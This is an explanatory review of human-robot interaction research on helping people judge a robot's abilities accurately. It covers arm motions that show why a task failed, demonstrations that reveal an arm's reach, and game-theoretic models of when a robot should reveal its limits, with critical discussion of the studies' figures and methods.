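In the delegation example, it makes sense to delegate when the robot's capability is above 0.73. Suppose its true capability is 0.8. One person believes it is 0.9 and another believes it is 0.75, so both rightly delegate. A cautious introduction then lowers each estimate by 0.1. The first person's estimate is now correct, but they still delegate, so they gain nothing. The second person now believes the capability is 0.65, so they do the task themselves and lose 0.2 each time.

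Stating the true success rate would work better, because anyone who believed it would move towards 0.8, whether their estimate had been too high or too low. But a single figure applies to a particular task in particular conditions, and people may need to know something else. A designer who writes one introduction for everyone has to guess what people need to know, and a leaflet or video cannot detect that a child still expects to take the robot home. Ligthart and colleagues' third strategy would have the robot work this out itself. It could use its model of a person's beliefs to choose what to demonstrate or when to give a warning during use.

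## Showing through motion what a robot cannot do

People may learn little from watching a robot fail. If a robot grips a cup and then stops, the cup may be too heavy, the battery may be flat, or the software may have crashed. The robot may even stop before anyone can tell what it was going to do with the cup. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) propose a movement that shows both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. When the robot's hand gets stuck, the rest of its body acts out the movement the hand would have made.

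Earlier robots mostly repeated their failures, which works for some problems. In *Motion Overlap for a Mobile Robot to Express its Mind*, Kobayashi and Yamada (2007) had a small sweeping robot move back and forth to show that it needed help. Most users helped it, and the results differed significantly from those with buzzers and blinking lights. People can usually see what is blocking a sweeping robot, but they can't see how much a cup weighs or whether a cabinet is locked.

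### Acting out the task with a stuck hand

With a heavy cup, the robot first carries out the task as usual until its hand is closed around the cup and it can get no further. It then makes what Kwon and colleagues call an *attempt*. Its hand stays still while its elbow rises, as if to lift the cup. The robot then lowers its elbow and repeats the cycle twice more.

The robot finds the attempt by trajectory optimisation. A trajectory ξ is a series of configurations ξ₀, ξ₁ and so on, each of which describes the position of the robot's joints at one moment. The robot looks for the trajectory that minimises

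c(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

on two conditions: the hand must stay at the point of failure throughout, and the robot must not collide with anything. The first term, c, is lower the more the attempt resembles the successful movement. The second adds up the squared changes from one configuration to the next, which favours small, even steps. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Because the hand can't move, the resemblance has to come from other parts of the robot. Kwon and colleagues compared three versions of c:

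- The configuration cost compares the change in the robot's joints with the change that success would have required.
- The workspace cost compares the movements of the elbow and shoulder with the movements those same parts would have made if the robot had succeeded.
- The hand-imitation cost compares the movements of the elbow, shoulder and base with the movement that the *hand* would have made.

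The third cost is the sum of d(m, h) over the three body parts, where m is the body part's movement, h is the movement the hand would have made, and d measures how different two movements are.

### Scoring a movement

Kwon and colleagues also tried three versions of d. The squared distance, ‖m − h‖², is lowest when the two movements have the same direction and size. The negative dot product, −‖m‖ ‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the movements, keeps falling as m gets longer. It therefore rewards exaggeration, which makes an attempt easier to notice. The third measure raises the cosine to a power k:

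d = −‖m‖ ‖h‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

With k = 1, this is the negative dot product. If the hand would have moved a distance of 1, the elbow's possible movements score as follows, where lower is better.

| Movement of the elbow | Squared distance | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, 60 degrees off | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Length 0.3, right direction | 0.49 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Length 2, right direction | 1 | −2 | −2 |
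| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and its cube is 0.125. At k = 1, the large movement in the wrong direction scores higher than the small one in the right direction, but at k = 3 it scores lower. Raising k therefore makes direction matter more than size. The squared distance gives a movement of twice the right length the same score as no movement. An even k would not work, because it would score lowering the elbow as highly as raising it.

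Kwon and colleagues compared the options on a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, using k = 9. With the hand-imitation cost and the third distance measure, the robot raised its elbow to show lifting and rolled towards an immovable shelf to show pushing. With the squared distance, it barely moved when pushing, and with the dot product, its elbow twisted inwards when lifting.

With the other two costs, the robot copies how the body moves during a successful task, but that movement may not look like the task. When an arm pushes something away, it straightens, so its elbow swings inwards. With the workspace cost, the robot copied that swing and veered left instead of seeming to push. With the configuration cost, the robot's elbow dropped during the lift, and the robot moved away from the shelf during the push, which a viewer could mistake for pulling.

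Kwon and colleagues themselves chose the hand-imitation version by looking at these movements. They didn't ask viewers to compare the three versions, so their studies test only that one. For the videos in those studies, they set k to 3 and added three more tasks: pushing a shelf sideways, opening a locked cabinet and turning a locked door handle. The computer needed about half a second to find an attempt if the base stayed still and a few seconds if it moved, so a robot could respond to a failure as it happened.

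The method requires a robot with spare joints. Holding a hand's position and orientation fixed imposes six constraints, so a six-joint arm on a fixed base generally couldn't move at all. Each of the PR2's arms has seven joints.

### Speed and repetition

The timing of a movement affects how people judge a robot even when its path stays the same. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people an arm carrying a cup at two speeds, with and without a pause. Pausing made the robot seem less competent and less confident. Moving faster made the robot seem more confident and the cup seem lighter, but hardly changed how competent the robot seemed.

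Kwon and colleagues therefore tested the speed of the attempt with 60 people online. Each person watched three versions of the motion for one of the five tasks, with the attempt faster than, slower than, or as fast as the reversal. The fast attempt came first in 58% of rankings. According to Huang's thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), participants rated the cause of the failure clearer on average with the fast attempt (3.4 out of 5) than with equal speeds (3.0) or a slow attempt (2.9). The goal was about equally clear with the fast attempt (4.3) and with equal speeds (4.2).

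Another 60 people compared a single attempt with three in a row. Repetition raised the rating for how easy the goal was to identify from 3.4 to 4.3, and the rating for how clear the cause was from 2.3 to 3.1.

The viewers in these two studies already knew what the robot was trying to do and why it had failed. They judged how well a movement expressed this, which is much easier than working it out from the movement. Their ratings are a reasonable way to choose a speed, but testing whether the movement explains the robot's goal and failure requires viewers who don't already know them.

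### Working out the goal and the cause

Kwon and colleagues recruited 120 such viewers for the main study, 24 for each task. Half watched the new movement. The other half watched a robot that only repeated its failure, going to the point of failure, backing away and returning, with the same timing and number of repetitions as the new movement. Viewers described the robot's goal in their own words, then rated and ranked four possible goals. They did the same for the cause of the failure, with five possible causes.

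With the new movement, 95% of viewers ranked the right goal first, compared with 60% for the repeated failure. Most of the improvement came from the two pushing tasks. Huang reports that the average rating of the correct goal rose from 2.7 to 4.3 for pushing and from 3.5 to 4.9 for pushing sideways, but by no more than 0.2 for the other three tasks. A robot that grips a cup is probably trying to lift it, but one that puts its hand on a shelf could have many different goals.

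The average rank of the correct cause improved from 3.02 to 1.98. If viewers ranked all five causes, random rankings would average 3, so those who saw the repeated failure seem to have learned nothing about the cause. The score of 1.98 is better than it looks because another option, that the robot was not strong enough, was also reasonable. Someone who ranked these two causes first and second in random order would give the correct one an average rank of 1.5. The other three options were a mechanical or software fault, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission.

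The heavy cup was the hardest failure to explain. The rating of its correct cause rose only from 2.0 to 2.5, still below the midpoint of the scale. Twelve people watched each version of a task, so figures for single tasks are rough, but the cup is the example Kwon and colleagues use to introduce their method.

### More trust in a robot that failed

Kwon and colleagues then showed each viewer the other version as well and asked for ratings of both robots. Huang gives the averages:

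| Statement | Repeated failure | New movement |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is trustworthy | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Its motion made me want to help it | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| It is a good teammate | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| I would be willing to collaborate with it | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Seeing the two robots side by side probably exaggerated these differences. Of the people who had watched only the repeated failure, 60% had ranked the right goal first. Yet when comparing the robots, viewers rated that one only 1.7 for how easy it was to tell its goal, and the other 4.7.

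Both robots failed at the same task, so the increase in trust can't reflect a greater ability to do it. The increase may still be justified if viewers took "trustworthy" to mean that the robot would let people know when it was stuck. If they took it to mean that the robot would succeed more often, the movement produced overtrust. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these meanings. The new movement also reminded viewers more of a Disney or Pixar character (2.6 against 2.1), so some of the increase may come from the robot's charm. The apology in Lee and colleagues' Coke survey raised ratings of competence in much the same way.

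The wish to help is more clearly useful, because a person who knows that a cup is too heavy for the robot can lift it instead. But these viewers only watched videos, and people who want to help don't always succeed. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) measures what happens after a robot asks for help in a game. Given the same requests, experts succeeded 76.2% of the time and novices 47.9%, even though the people who wrote the requests knew what information a listener might lack. A similar experiment could test whether the elbow movement leads to useful help.

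### From one failure to the next task

Kwon and colleagues hoped that viewers would also "make more accurate generalizations of the robot's capability across different tasks," but they didn't test this. Their participants explained one failure and never predicted what the robot could do next, so the study is evidence that viewers understood the failure, but not that they judged the robot's abilities more accurately.

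The difference matters because the two acceptable explanations for the cup lead to different predictions. The robot may lift almost any other cup if this one was unusually heavy, but may drop most of them if its arm is weak. Suppose it would lift 95% of other cups in the first case and 20% in the second, and a viewer considers the two equally likely. The viewer would then estimate a 57.5% chance that the robot lifts the next cup, which is off by 37.5 percentage points whichever explanation is true, even though this viewer would have done very well on the questionnaire. With the payoffs of the delegation example, the viewer would keep the task, which would be a mistake if the robot was strong.

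Another experiment in Huang's thesis comes closer to testing calibration. It showed 72 people how a program played Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, at moments when its choice of action mattered most. The participants then decided in which situations they would take control from it. Those who had seen the program make a wrong move at such a moment trusted it significantly less and took control more often. But almost half of those who had seen it act correctly still took control in a similar situation, so many people trusted the program too little even after seeing good examples.

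### Modelling what the viewer believes

Huang's thesis connects the arm's movement to an explicit model of a person's beliefs. In a simplified version, a robot moves around a grid with two goals, one worth more than the other, but a barrier keeps it from reaching either. An imagined viewer considers 44 combinations of which goal is worth more, how much power the robot has and whether the barrier blocks it. The viewer updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule while watching, and the robot chooses the path that makes the true combination most probable to the viewer.

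The resulting path takes the robot as close as it can get to the better goal, where it moves back and forth. In one example, this gives the truth a probability above 0.95. The repetition shows that the robot hasn't run out of power. To get this result, Huang had to assume that viewers treat closeness to a goal as a sign of preference, because a robot rewarded only for reaching a goal has no reason to move once every goal is out of reach.

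Imitating the hand is a shortcut that lets the arm skip this calculation. Some other designs choose a demonstration to suit the person's current belief, but this robot doesn't estimate what a particular person thinks. It makes the same movement for a newcomer and for an engineer who knows exactly how much it can lift, and it doesn't check whether either has understood.

### Failures the movement cannot explain

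The optimisation uses the point where the hand got stuck and the place it should have reached, but not what stopped it. The robot would therefore make the same attempt with a heavy cup, a cup glued to the table, or a light cup that a faulty sensor reported as heavy. This means the method depends on correctly diagnosing a real failure, unlike designs in which a robot deliberately fails at something it could do.

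The movement only works when the robot's hand can't move to its target, so it also can't express a failure to grasp or recognise an object. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024) included both failures in an experiment with a real robot that picked up and placed blocks. The robot explained its failures with head movements alone or combined with arm movements, projected images or speech. People preferred speech to the non-verbal and visual explanations because it was more like human behaviour. Speech can also convey details that an elbow movement can't, such as that a cup is glued down. Kwon and colleagues never compared their movement with speech, so movement may only have an advantage in noisy places or for robots without a voice. Their use of videos may be a smaller limitation, since Ngo's findings suggest that online and in-person studies can give consistent results.

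Some later designs use motion to show uncertainty. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may be physically able to do a task but unsure what it is looking at. They describe an arm's movement by how far it commits to the goal and how much it looks around. A confident arm moves directly to the object. A curious one keeps approaching but turns to look from side to side, a hesitant one pauses five times and backs away three times, and a fearful one pulls back abruptly and shivers.

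Bector and colleagues showed animations of these movements to 55 people and asked them to choose the state each one expressed from a list. The most common answer was always the intended state, which 47 people chose for confidence, 38 for fear, 34 for hesitation and 29 for curiosity. The animations were not based on anything a robot had actually failed to see, so the study tested whether people recognised the states, not whether they judged a robot's perception more accurately.

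*Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories* (2025) also develops hesitant arm movements to communicate capabilities and limitations. Bector and colleagues report that observers associate such movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success. A robot could therefore reduce overtrust by hesitating whenever it is likely to fail, but hesitating regardless of the risk would cause undertrust.

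People may also tire of watching a robot struggle. *ELEGNT* (2025) describes a lamp-like robot from Apple that stretches towards a note it can't reach before displaying a failure message. One viewer understood the motion, saying the robot "seemed to struggle", but another warned that people might grow impatient. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot acknowledged some of its failures and asked for help. Some participants found this useful, while others began to doubt its intelligence and its ability to work alone. If the robot couldn't recover by itself, those who doubted its ability to work alone had learned something true about it, even though they liked it less.

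## Demonstrating how far a robot arm can reach

A robot arm can reach only some parts of a table, and people who have never worked with the arm have to guess which. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2022) try to correct these guesses before the person and the robot start working together, in *Show Me What You Can Do*. Their method, *reachability-expressive motion planning*, plans a few movements that take the robot's hand through places where people don't expect it to go. Kwon and colleagues' stuck arm explained a single failure, but reach matters in any task that involves touching something. Someone who learns an arm's reach can therefore predict how it will do at tasks they have never seen it try.

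Reach can be hard to guess even for a simple arm. Two of the simulated robots in the study have two straight segments joined at an elbow. One has segments of 0.1 each, and the other has segments of 0.13 and 0.07. Both can stretch to 0.2. But even if its joints turned freely, the second arm could never bring its hand within 0.06 of its shoulder, because the shorter segment isn't long enough to reach back that far. Limits on the joints put other areas out of reach too.

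### The true reach map and the belief map

The method compares two maps of the workspace. The true reach map, f, is 1 wherever the hand can go and 0 everywhere else, and the robot can compute it from the geometry of its arm. The *belief map*, b, holds the person's estimate of the probability that the arm can reach each position. The person underestimates the arm where b is lower than f (for example, 0.2 where f is 1) and overestimates it where b is higher (0.7 where f is 0). The total mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between f and b over the whole workspace. The robot tries to bring this sum close to zero with as little demonstration as possible.

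The robot doesn't ask the person anything. It assumes a newcomer who finds every position equally believable, then predicts how each movement will change that person's mind. After a movement, the new belief in a position x is proportional to

b(x) × e^(−γd)

where d is the squared distance from x to the nearest point on the hand's path. The constant γ determines how far people generalise from what they saw. With γ = 1, a position on the path has its belief multiplied by 1, a position one unit away by 0.37, and a position two units away by 0.02. After rescaling, positions near the path have become more believable and distant ones less. With a larger γ, only positions very close to the path gain.

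This rule gives strange results when movements accumulate. Suppose the hand follows two parallel paths, two units apart. A position on either path gets a factor of 1 from one movement and 0.018 from the other, for a product of 0.018. A position midway between the paths gets 0.37 from each movement, for a product of 0.135. The simulated person is therefore about seven times as confident that the hand can reach a place it never touched as a place it did. A real person who had watched the hand touch a spot would hardly begin to doubt that it could reach there.

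Gao and colleagues noticed a related problem in their simulations. Accuracy fluctuated once the robot had shown many movements, which they attributed to the simulated person's limited memory. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they explain that areas the arm had already shown became uncertain again after it moved elsewhere. They also describe a fuller simulation of people's beliefs that links neighbouring positions, but the planner treats each position separately to keep the calculation manageable.

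### Sending the arm where people underestimate it

To plan a movement, the robot minimises

α × Σ e^(β(b(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξᵢ₊₁ − ξᵢ‖²

where ξᵢ is the arm's configuration at step i and xᵢ is the position of its hand. The hand must end at a given target, and the arm must not hit anything. The second sum is the same preference for small, even steps that Kwon and colleagues used. The first depends on what the person believes about each position along the way.

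Suppose the arm can reach two positions, and the person thinks the probability that it can reach them is 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With β = 1, the penalty for passing through the first is e^(0.2 − 1), or about 0.45, and the penalty for the second is e^(0.9 − 1), or about 0.90. The arm therefore visits the first, unless the detour sacrifices too much smoothness. A larger β strengthens this preference. With β = 5, the penalties are about 0.02 and 0.61, so the second is 33 times as large as the first instead of twice as large. Gao and colleagues chose constants such as β by trying many combinations and keeping those that made the simulated person most accurate.

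At the start, every position has the same belief and therefore the same cost, so the arm takes a smooth path to its target. From the second movement on, it bends its path through areas that earlier movements missed.

The robot must also decide where each movement starts and ends. It considers only starting configurations near the arm's neutral pose and only targets far from the hand's starting positions, because a short movement shows little. For a given number of movements, it tries sequences of starts and targets, plans each path, updates the belief map, and keeps the sequence that leaves the smallest total mismatch. It can then add one movement at a time and repeat the search until the improvement becomes negligible.

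An exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, since 50 pairs of starts and targets give 6.25 million sequences of four movements. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used a greedy search, which chooses the best next pair each time and requires planning only 200 movements. Most of the improvement in the simulations came from the first four movements, so they showed people four.

### Why overestimates are harder to correct

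Gao and colleagues' equations don't support their claim that their cost function also discourages the arm from visiting positions that people overestimate. At every position the hand visits, f is 1 because the hand reached it. The belief b can't be more than 1, so b − f is never above zero there, which means the person can't overestimate any position on the path.

| Person's belief | Cost if reachable (β = 1) | Cost if out of reach |
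|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.46 |

The last column contains the penalties for overestimates, which never apply because the arm can't visit those positions. For every position it can visit, the penalty is e^(−β) × e^(βb), where e^(−β) is constant. The true reach map could therefore be left out of this formula without changing any path, provided α were adjusted to match. In effect, the planner sends the hand to reachable positions where belief is low.

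This could even create overestimates near the edge of the arm's reach. If people doubt that the arm can reach the edge, the cost there is low, so the hand goes there. But the belief rule considers only distance. With γ = 1, a position 0.1 units beyond the edge has its belief multiplied by 0.99, almost the same as at the edge. The movement shows that the arm can reach the edge but not that it can reach no further, and the path's cost doesn't include the resulting overestimate.

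The robot accounts for overestimates when it chooses its starts and targets, because the total mismatch covers the whole workspace, including places the arm can't reach. A sequence scores worse if it leaves the simulated person believing the arm can reach them. But the robot can weaken this belief only by keeping its hand away from those places, which works if people conclude that the arm can't reach the places it didn't go.

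Whether people should conclude that a robot arm can't reach the places it doesn't go depends on why they think it is moving. Suppose someone thinks an arm is equally likely to be able or unable to reach the far end of a table, then watches four movements that all stay at the near end. If the movements look like ordinary work, the person may think an arm that could reach the far end would still have a 60% chance of staying at the near end. Their belief that the arm can reach the far end then drops only from 0.5 to 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38. If they know the arm is trying to show everywhere it can reach, they may think an arm that could reach the far end would have only a 5% chance of leaving it out, and their belief drops to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05.

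Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* that people behaved differently when they were showing someone a task than when they were just doing it, and that even standard learning algorithms learned better from the demonstrations meant to teach. A robot might therefore correct more overestimates by announcing that it is about to show its full reach. Gao and colleagues mention that participants received a brief introduction, but don't say whether it told them the robot would be showing its full reach.

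The arm could also stretch towards a cup and stop short, much like the movements that robots make at a point of failure. But the belief rule would then make the simulated person *more* confident that the arm could reach the cup, because the hand would end up close to it. To plan demonstrations like this, the robot would need a rule that treats a failed attempt as evidence that the arm can't reach.

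The method is currently much better suited to correcting undertrust than overtrust, because someone who believes the arm can reach the whole table will see four movements that are all consistent with that belief. Correcting underestimates of reach can improve safety as well as efficiency, since a person who thinks an arm can't reach them may stand where it can hit them.

### Three robots and four demonstrations

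Gao and colleagues tested the method online with 202 people. Each person worked in simulation with the two simple jointed arms and with the right arm of a PR2, the robot that Kwon and colleagues used. For each robot, they watched four demonstrations and then marked which positions they thought the hand could reach, out of 36 for the simple arms and 25 for the PR2. They then cleared a table with the robot and rated it.

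Each person saw one of three kinds of demonstration. Some saw movements planned with the belief map. Others saw ordinary motion, which came from the same planner with a belief map that never changed, so the arm took a smooth path to each target. The rest saw a sweep, in which the hand moved through the workspace from one unvisited point to another.

The researchers scored people's answers by *intersection over union*, which is the number of positions that were both marked and reachable divided by the number that were marked, reachable or both. People who had seen the planned movements scored 65% better than those who had seen ordinary motion and 32% better than those who had seen the sweep. Both differences were highly significant. The researchers analyzed each person's three answers as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty, but the effect on accuracy is large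 enough that this probably doesn't matter.

The sweep may have been a weak comparison. The workshop version of Gao and colleagues' paper reports the same number of participants and the same percentages as the final version, but says that the arm moved randomly in this condition. The final version still refers to the sweep's "stochastic nature", and says the sweep visited only as many points as there were demonstrations in the other conditions. People might have learned more from an arm that methodically traced the edge of its reach, or from a picture of the true reach map, which the robot already needs for its planning, but the study tested neither.

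The score doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in overtrust. Suppose an arm can reach 18 of the 36 positions. Someone who underestimates it and marks only nine of those 18 scores 9/18, or 0.5. Someone who overestimates it and marks all 36 scores 18/36, also 0.5. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from people who stopped underestimating the arm, as one would expect from the equations. The researchers recorded every selection, so they could have counted missed and wrongly marked positions separately, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend, but they report only the combined score.

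### Better estimates and better teamwork

In the table-clearing task, the person and the robot took turns removing four objects, with the person going first. The person could reach all four, but the robot could reach only two. If the person took the two that the robot couldn't reach, the team finished in two rounds and earned 2 points. If the person took one that the robot could reach, the robot later had no object within reach, so the team needed three rounds and earned 0 points.

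Teams did significantly better after the planned movements than after ordinary motion, but not significantly better than after the sweep. People who watched the sweep were clearly less accurate about the arm's reach, but this made no reliable difference to their results. Across all conditions, the correlation between accuracy and reward was only 0.203, so accuracy accounted for about 4% of the variation in reward.

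The task partly explains this. Someone choosing objects at random would have a one-in-two chance of choosing correctly in each of the two rounds, and so would earn the 2 points a quarter of the time. To do better, they only needed to know which two objects were hardest for the robot to reach. They could do this even if they overestimated the arm's reach everywhere, but could fail after misjudging a single position if an object was there. The result is good evidence that the planned movements lead to better decisions than ordinary motion, but not that they lead to better decisions than a simple sweep.

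### Feeling informed and being informed

After working with each robot, people rated how much they agreed that "It is easy to tell where the robot's hand can reach." Their ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how accurately they could tell (a correlation of 0.109). How much people said they could rely on the robot was even less related to how well they relied on it in the task (a correlation of 0.019).

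People who had seen the sweep were more accurate than those who had seen ordinary motion, but they tended to find the robot's reach harder to tell. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have preferred ordinary motion, even though it taught people least. The workshop version of Gao and colleagues' paper notes that the arm moved unpredictably in the condition it calls random. Viewers may have thought the arm's limit was easy to see because its movement was easy to follow.

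People rated the planned movements highest for predictability and for how easily they could tell the arm's reach, but only the difference from the sweep was significant. Trust didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Gao and colleagues also say the robot seemed more reliable, but the only significant result for this is in the workshop version (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant when they changed the statistical test.

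These correlations probably exaggerate the gap. Each rating was a single answer on a 7-point scale, which people may use differently. People also gave their ratings after clearing the table, so the result could have affected them. But these problems applied to every condition, so they don't easily explain why people who watched the sweep knew more about the arm but rated their understanding of it lower.

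People can also misjudge a robot's priorities. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used a simulated delivery robot that was penalized as much for crossing mud as for making three ordinary moves. A two-move detour shows people that the robot avoids mud. Someone may then overestimate how far it will go to do so and expect it to make a four-move detour as well, so the robot next drives straight through the mud when the detour would take four moves. This robot can correct errors in both directions through its actions, but an arm can't correct errors about places beyond its reach that way.

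The delivery robot also checks its guesses about what the person believes. It keeps a large, weighted set of beliefs the person might hold and lowers the weights of those that don't fit the demonstrations. It then asks the person to predict its route in a new setting. If the answer is wrong, the robot adjusts the weights again and gives another demonstration aimed at that mistake. But the arm's planner would continue with its four movements even if the person had misunderstood the first.

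In a study of 206 people, predictions had 43% less *regret* after this full teaching loop than after demonstrations alone (an average of 0.24 versus 0.42). Regret is the reward the robot would lose by following the person's predicted route instead of its own best one. Both groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. Most of the improvement came from the harder of two tasks. How well people felt they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the kinds of teaching (p = 0.41). In the harder task, people who took tests without getting extra demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who took no tests. The researchers suspect that people get frustrated when they discover a gap in their understanding and get no help with it.

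In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed participants a route that the robot would not take and had them explain what was wrong with it and correct it. A similar exercise might help people who overestimate a robot arm's reach. They could look at a picture of the arm touching a distant cup and work out why that is impossible. However, the experiment had only 39 participants in three groups, and Narayan found no significant benefit, either immediately afterwards or a day or so later.

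Narayan noticed in pilot sessions that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If this is common, people will give higher ratings to demonstrations that tell them nothing new. Gao and colleagues' planner instead sends the arm to the places where people least expect to see it.

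## Learning each other's abilities while working together

While a person and a robot work together, teaching the person about the robot's limits can lower the team's score, because the robot may have to fail at part of the job or stop to make a gesture. The person's better understanding has to make up for the lost points. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) works out when this happens, assuming the robot knows what the person wants and what the person can do. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) drops both assumptions, so the robot has to learn about the person while the person is learning about it.

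### When revealing a limit is worth the cost

In Nikolaidis and colleagues' task, a person puts cups in a blue bin while a robot arm moves two bottles to a red one. The arm has two limits that newcomers don't know about. It can't detect a green bin in its way, so it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle while the bottle is full of water. The person can prevent both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle. The team scores a point for each object in the bins at the end of a round:

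| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, newcomers only clear cups, because they have no reason to do anything else. After the robot tries an action, the person learns the true payoffs of that action with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. They learn nothing about actions the robot hasn't tried. Nikolaidis and colleagues set α to 0.9, which gives these expected totals:

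| Robot's action in every round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 4 | 6 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Pick up both bottles | 3.6 | 7.6 |

The robot should stay idle if there are two rounds to play, but if there are three, it should try both bottles at once. It should do this even though it will probably score zero, because the person will probably empty the bottle from then on.

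Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that, if the robot can observe whether the person has learned, it should stop teaching after the first success and keep to the best action the person understands until the end. A lesson helps in every remaining round, so any lesson worth teaching late would have been more useful earlier. This rule makes the best plan quick to compute. If the robot can't observe learning, each action may be untried, tried, or known to be understood, and the number of combinations triples with every action added.

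The researchers tested the model with 60 people, who each played three rounds. The comparison robot assumed that a person who learned from one of its actions learned about all of them. It therefore tried only the closest bottle in the first round, because failing with that one was a smaller loss than failing with both, and tried both in the second. But seeing a bin fall off a table doesn't teach people how much an arm can lift, and in one group, six of the ten people left the bottle full in the second round. Teams with the robot that modelled each lesson separately scored 42% more when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when an experimenter asked them and entered the answer.

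Both robots ended up trying to lift both bottles, so the experiment shows that it helps to model what each failure reveals. The experiment didn't test whether failing on purpose works better than playing safe, because no group worked with an idle robot.

People also learned less readily than the model assumed. It assumed that 90% would empty the bottle in the second round, but in one group only eight of eleven (73%) did. With α at 0.73, trying both bottles would still be the best plan, scoring 6.6 points against 6.3 for the closest bottle and 6 for staying idle. The plans score the same when α is about 0.63. Three of the eleven had already emptied the bottle in the first round, before they saw the failure, because they had time. If those three did so again, the failure changed the behaviour of only five of the other eight (63%).

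Even that figure depended on participants getting help to understand the failure. The experimenter announced it, and participants saw an error message about torque limits and heard a short explanation of torque. If a robot simply stopped moving, too few people might learn from the failure to make it worthwhile.

### Learning about the person at the same time

In a wider overview, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe collaboration as a two-player game in which the players lack some information. In the table-clearing game, only the person lacks information. Lee, Fong and colleagues consider a case where the person can't tell the robot directly what they want, and neither knows the other's abilities. Their model, the TICC-POMDP (for trust, intent, capability and calibration), tracks three things the robot can't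 see: the person's goal, the person's ability at each action, and the person's belief about the robot's ability at each action.

The model doesn't reduce that belief to a single level of trust, which fits what Xie and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found with their drone game.

The robot has to estimate the person's goal and ability together, because each affects how it should interpret what the person does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an item is on someone's shopping list. If they want it and can pick it up, they reach for it in the first round 80% of the time, and otherwise they never do. If they don't reach for it, a robot that assumes they can pick it up puts the chance that they want it at 0.1/0.6, or 17%. A robot that thinks they have only a 50% chance of being able to pick it up puts it at 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The robot should fetch items that the person wants but can't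 pick up, and the second robot is less likely to ignore them.

### Separating ability from physics

The TICC-POMDP splits the result of an action into two questions: whether the attempt succeeds, and what happens to the world if it does or doesn't. If p is the chance that someone succeeds at action a, then

P(next state) = p × P(next state if a succeeds) + (1 − p) × P(next state if a fails).

The two probabilities on the right describe physics, so they are the same for a person and a robot. Whoever tries to pick up a can, it leaves the shelf if they succeed and stays there if they fail. Only p depends on who is acting. The robot can therefore estimate a person's ability without learning new physics, and can represent a person's misjudgement of the robot as a wrong value of p.

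Like Guo and Yang's model of trust in drones, the TICC-POMDP stores a person's belief about p as two *experience counts*, one for successes and one for failures. A person with one of each, real or imagined, believes the success rate is 0.5. Larger counts represent a firmer belief. Two more failures would lower this person's estimate to 0.25, but would lower the estimate of someone with 10 successes and 10 failures only from 0.5 to 10/22, or about 0.45.

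The robot can add to these counts by attempting an action or by signalling that it can't do it. Suppose there is an item it can never pick up, and the person starts with counts of one and one. Each signal adds a failure:

| Signals of inability | Successes, failures | Believed success rate | Overlap with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
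| 3 | 1, 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The *overlap* measures how well the person's belief matches the truth. It equals the chance of failure the person expects for an item the robot never picks up, and the chance of success they expect for an item it always picks up. In the second case, the robot can raise the overlap by succeeding. The first signal in the table adds 0.17 to the overlap, the second 0.08 and the third 0.05.

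The robot receives a *calibration reward* for this overlap in addition to its reward for the task. The calibration reward is for accuracy rather than confidence, so the robot receives more of it by lowering a person's estimate when that estimate is too high, which is contrary to the strategy of maximising trust.

### Paying for accuracy

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot has no calibration reward. It reveals a limit only when doing so raises the team's expected score, so it doesn't correct harmless errors like the one in the delegation example. With a calibration reward, a robot is rewarded for correcting those errors too, even if it has to interrupt the work.

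Rewarding a robot for correcting people's beliefs about its abilities can be useful even when an error does no harm on the current task, because the same error can cause problems on the next. The reward also gives the robot an immediate reason to teach, which can matter if it plans only a few steps ahead and would otherwise miss the later benefits. But the designer has to decide how many points of task reward an accurate belief is worth. If the value is too high, the robot will spend its time gesturing to teach people instead of doing the task.

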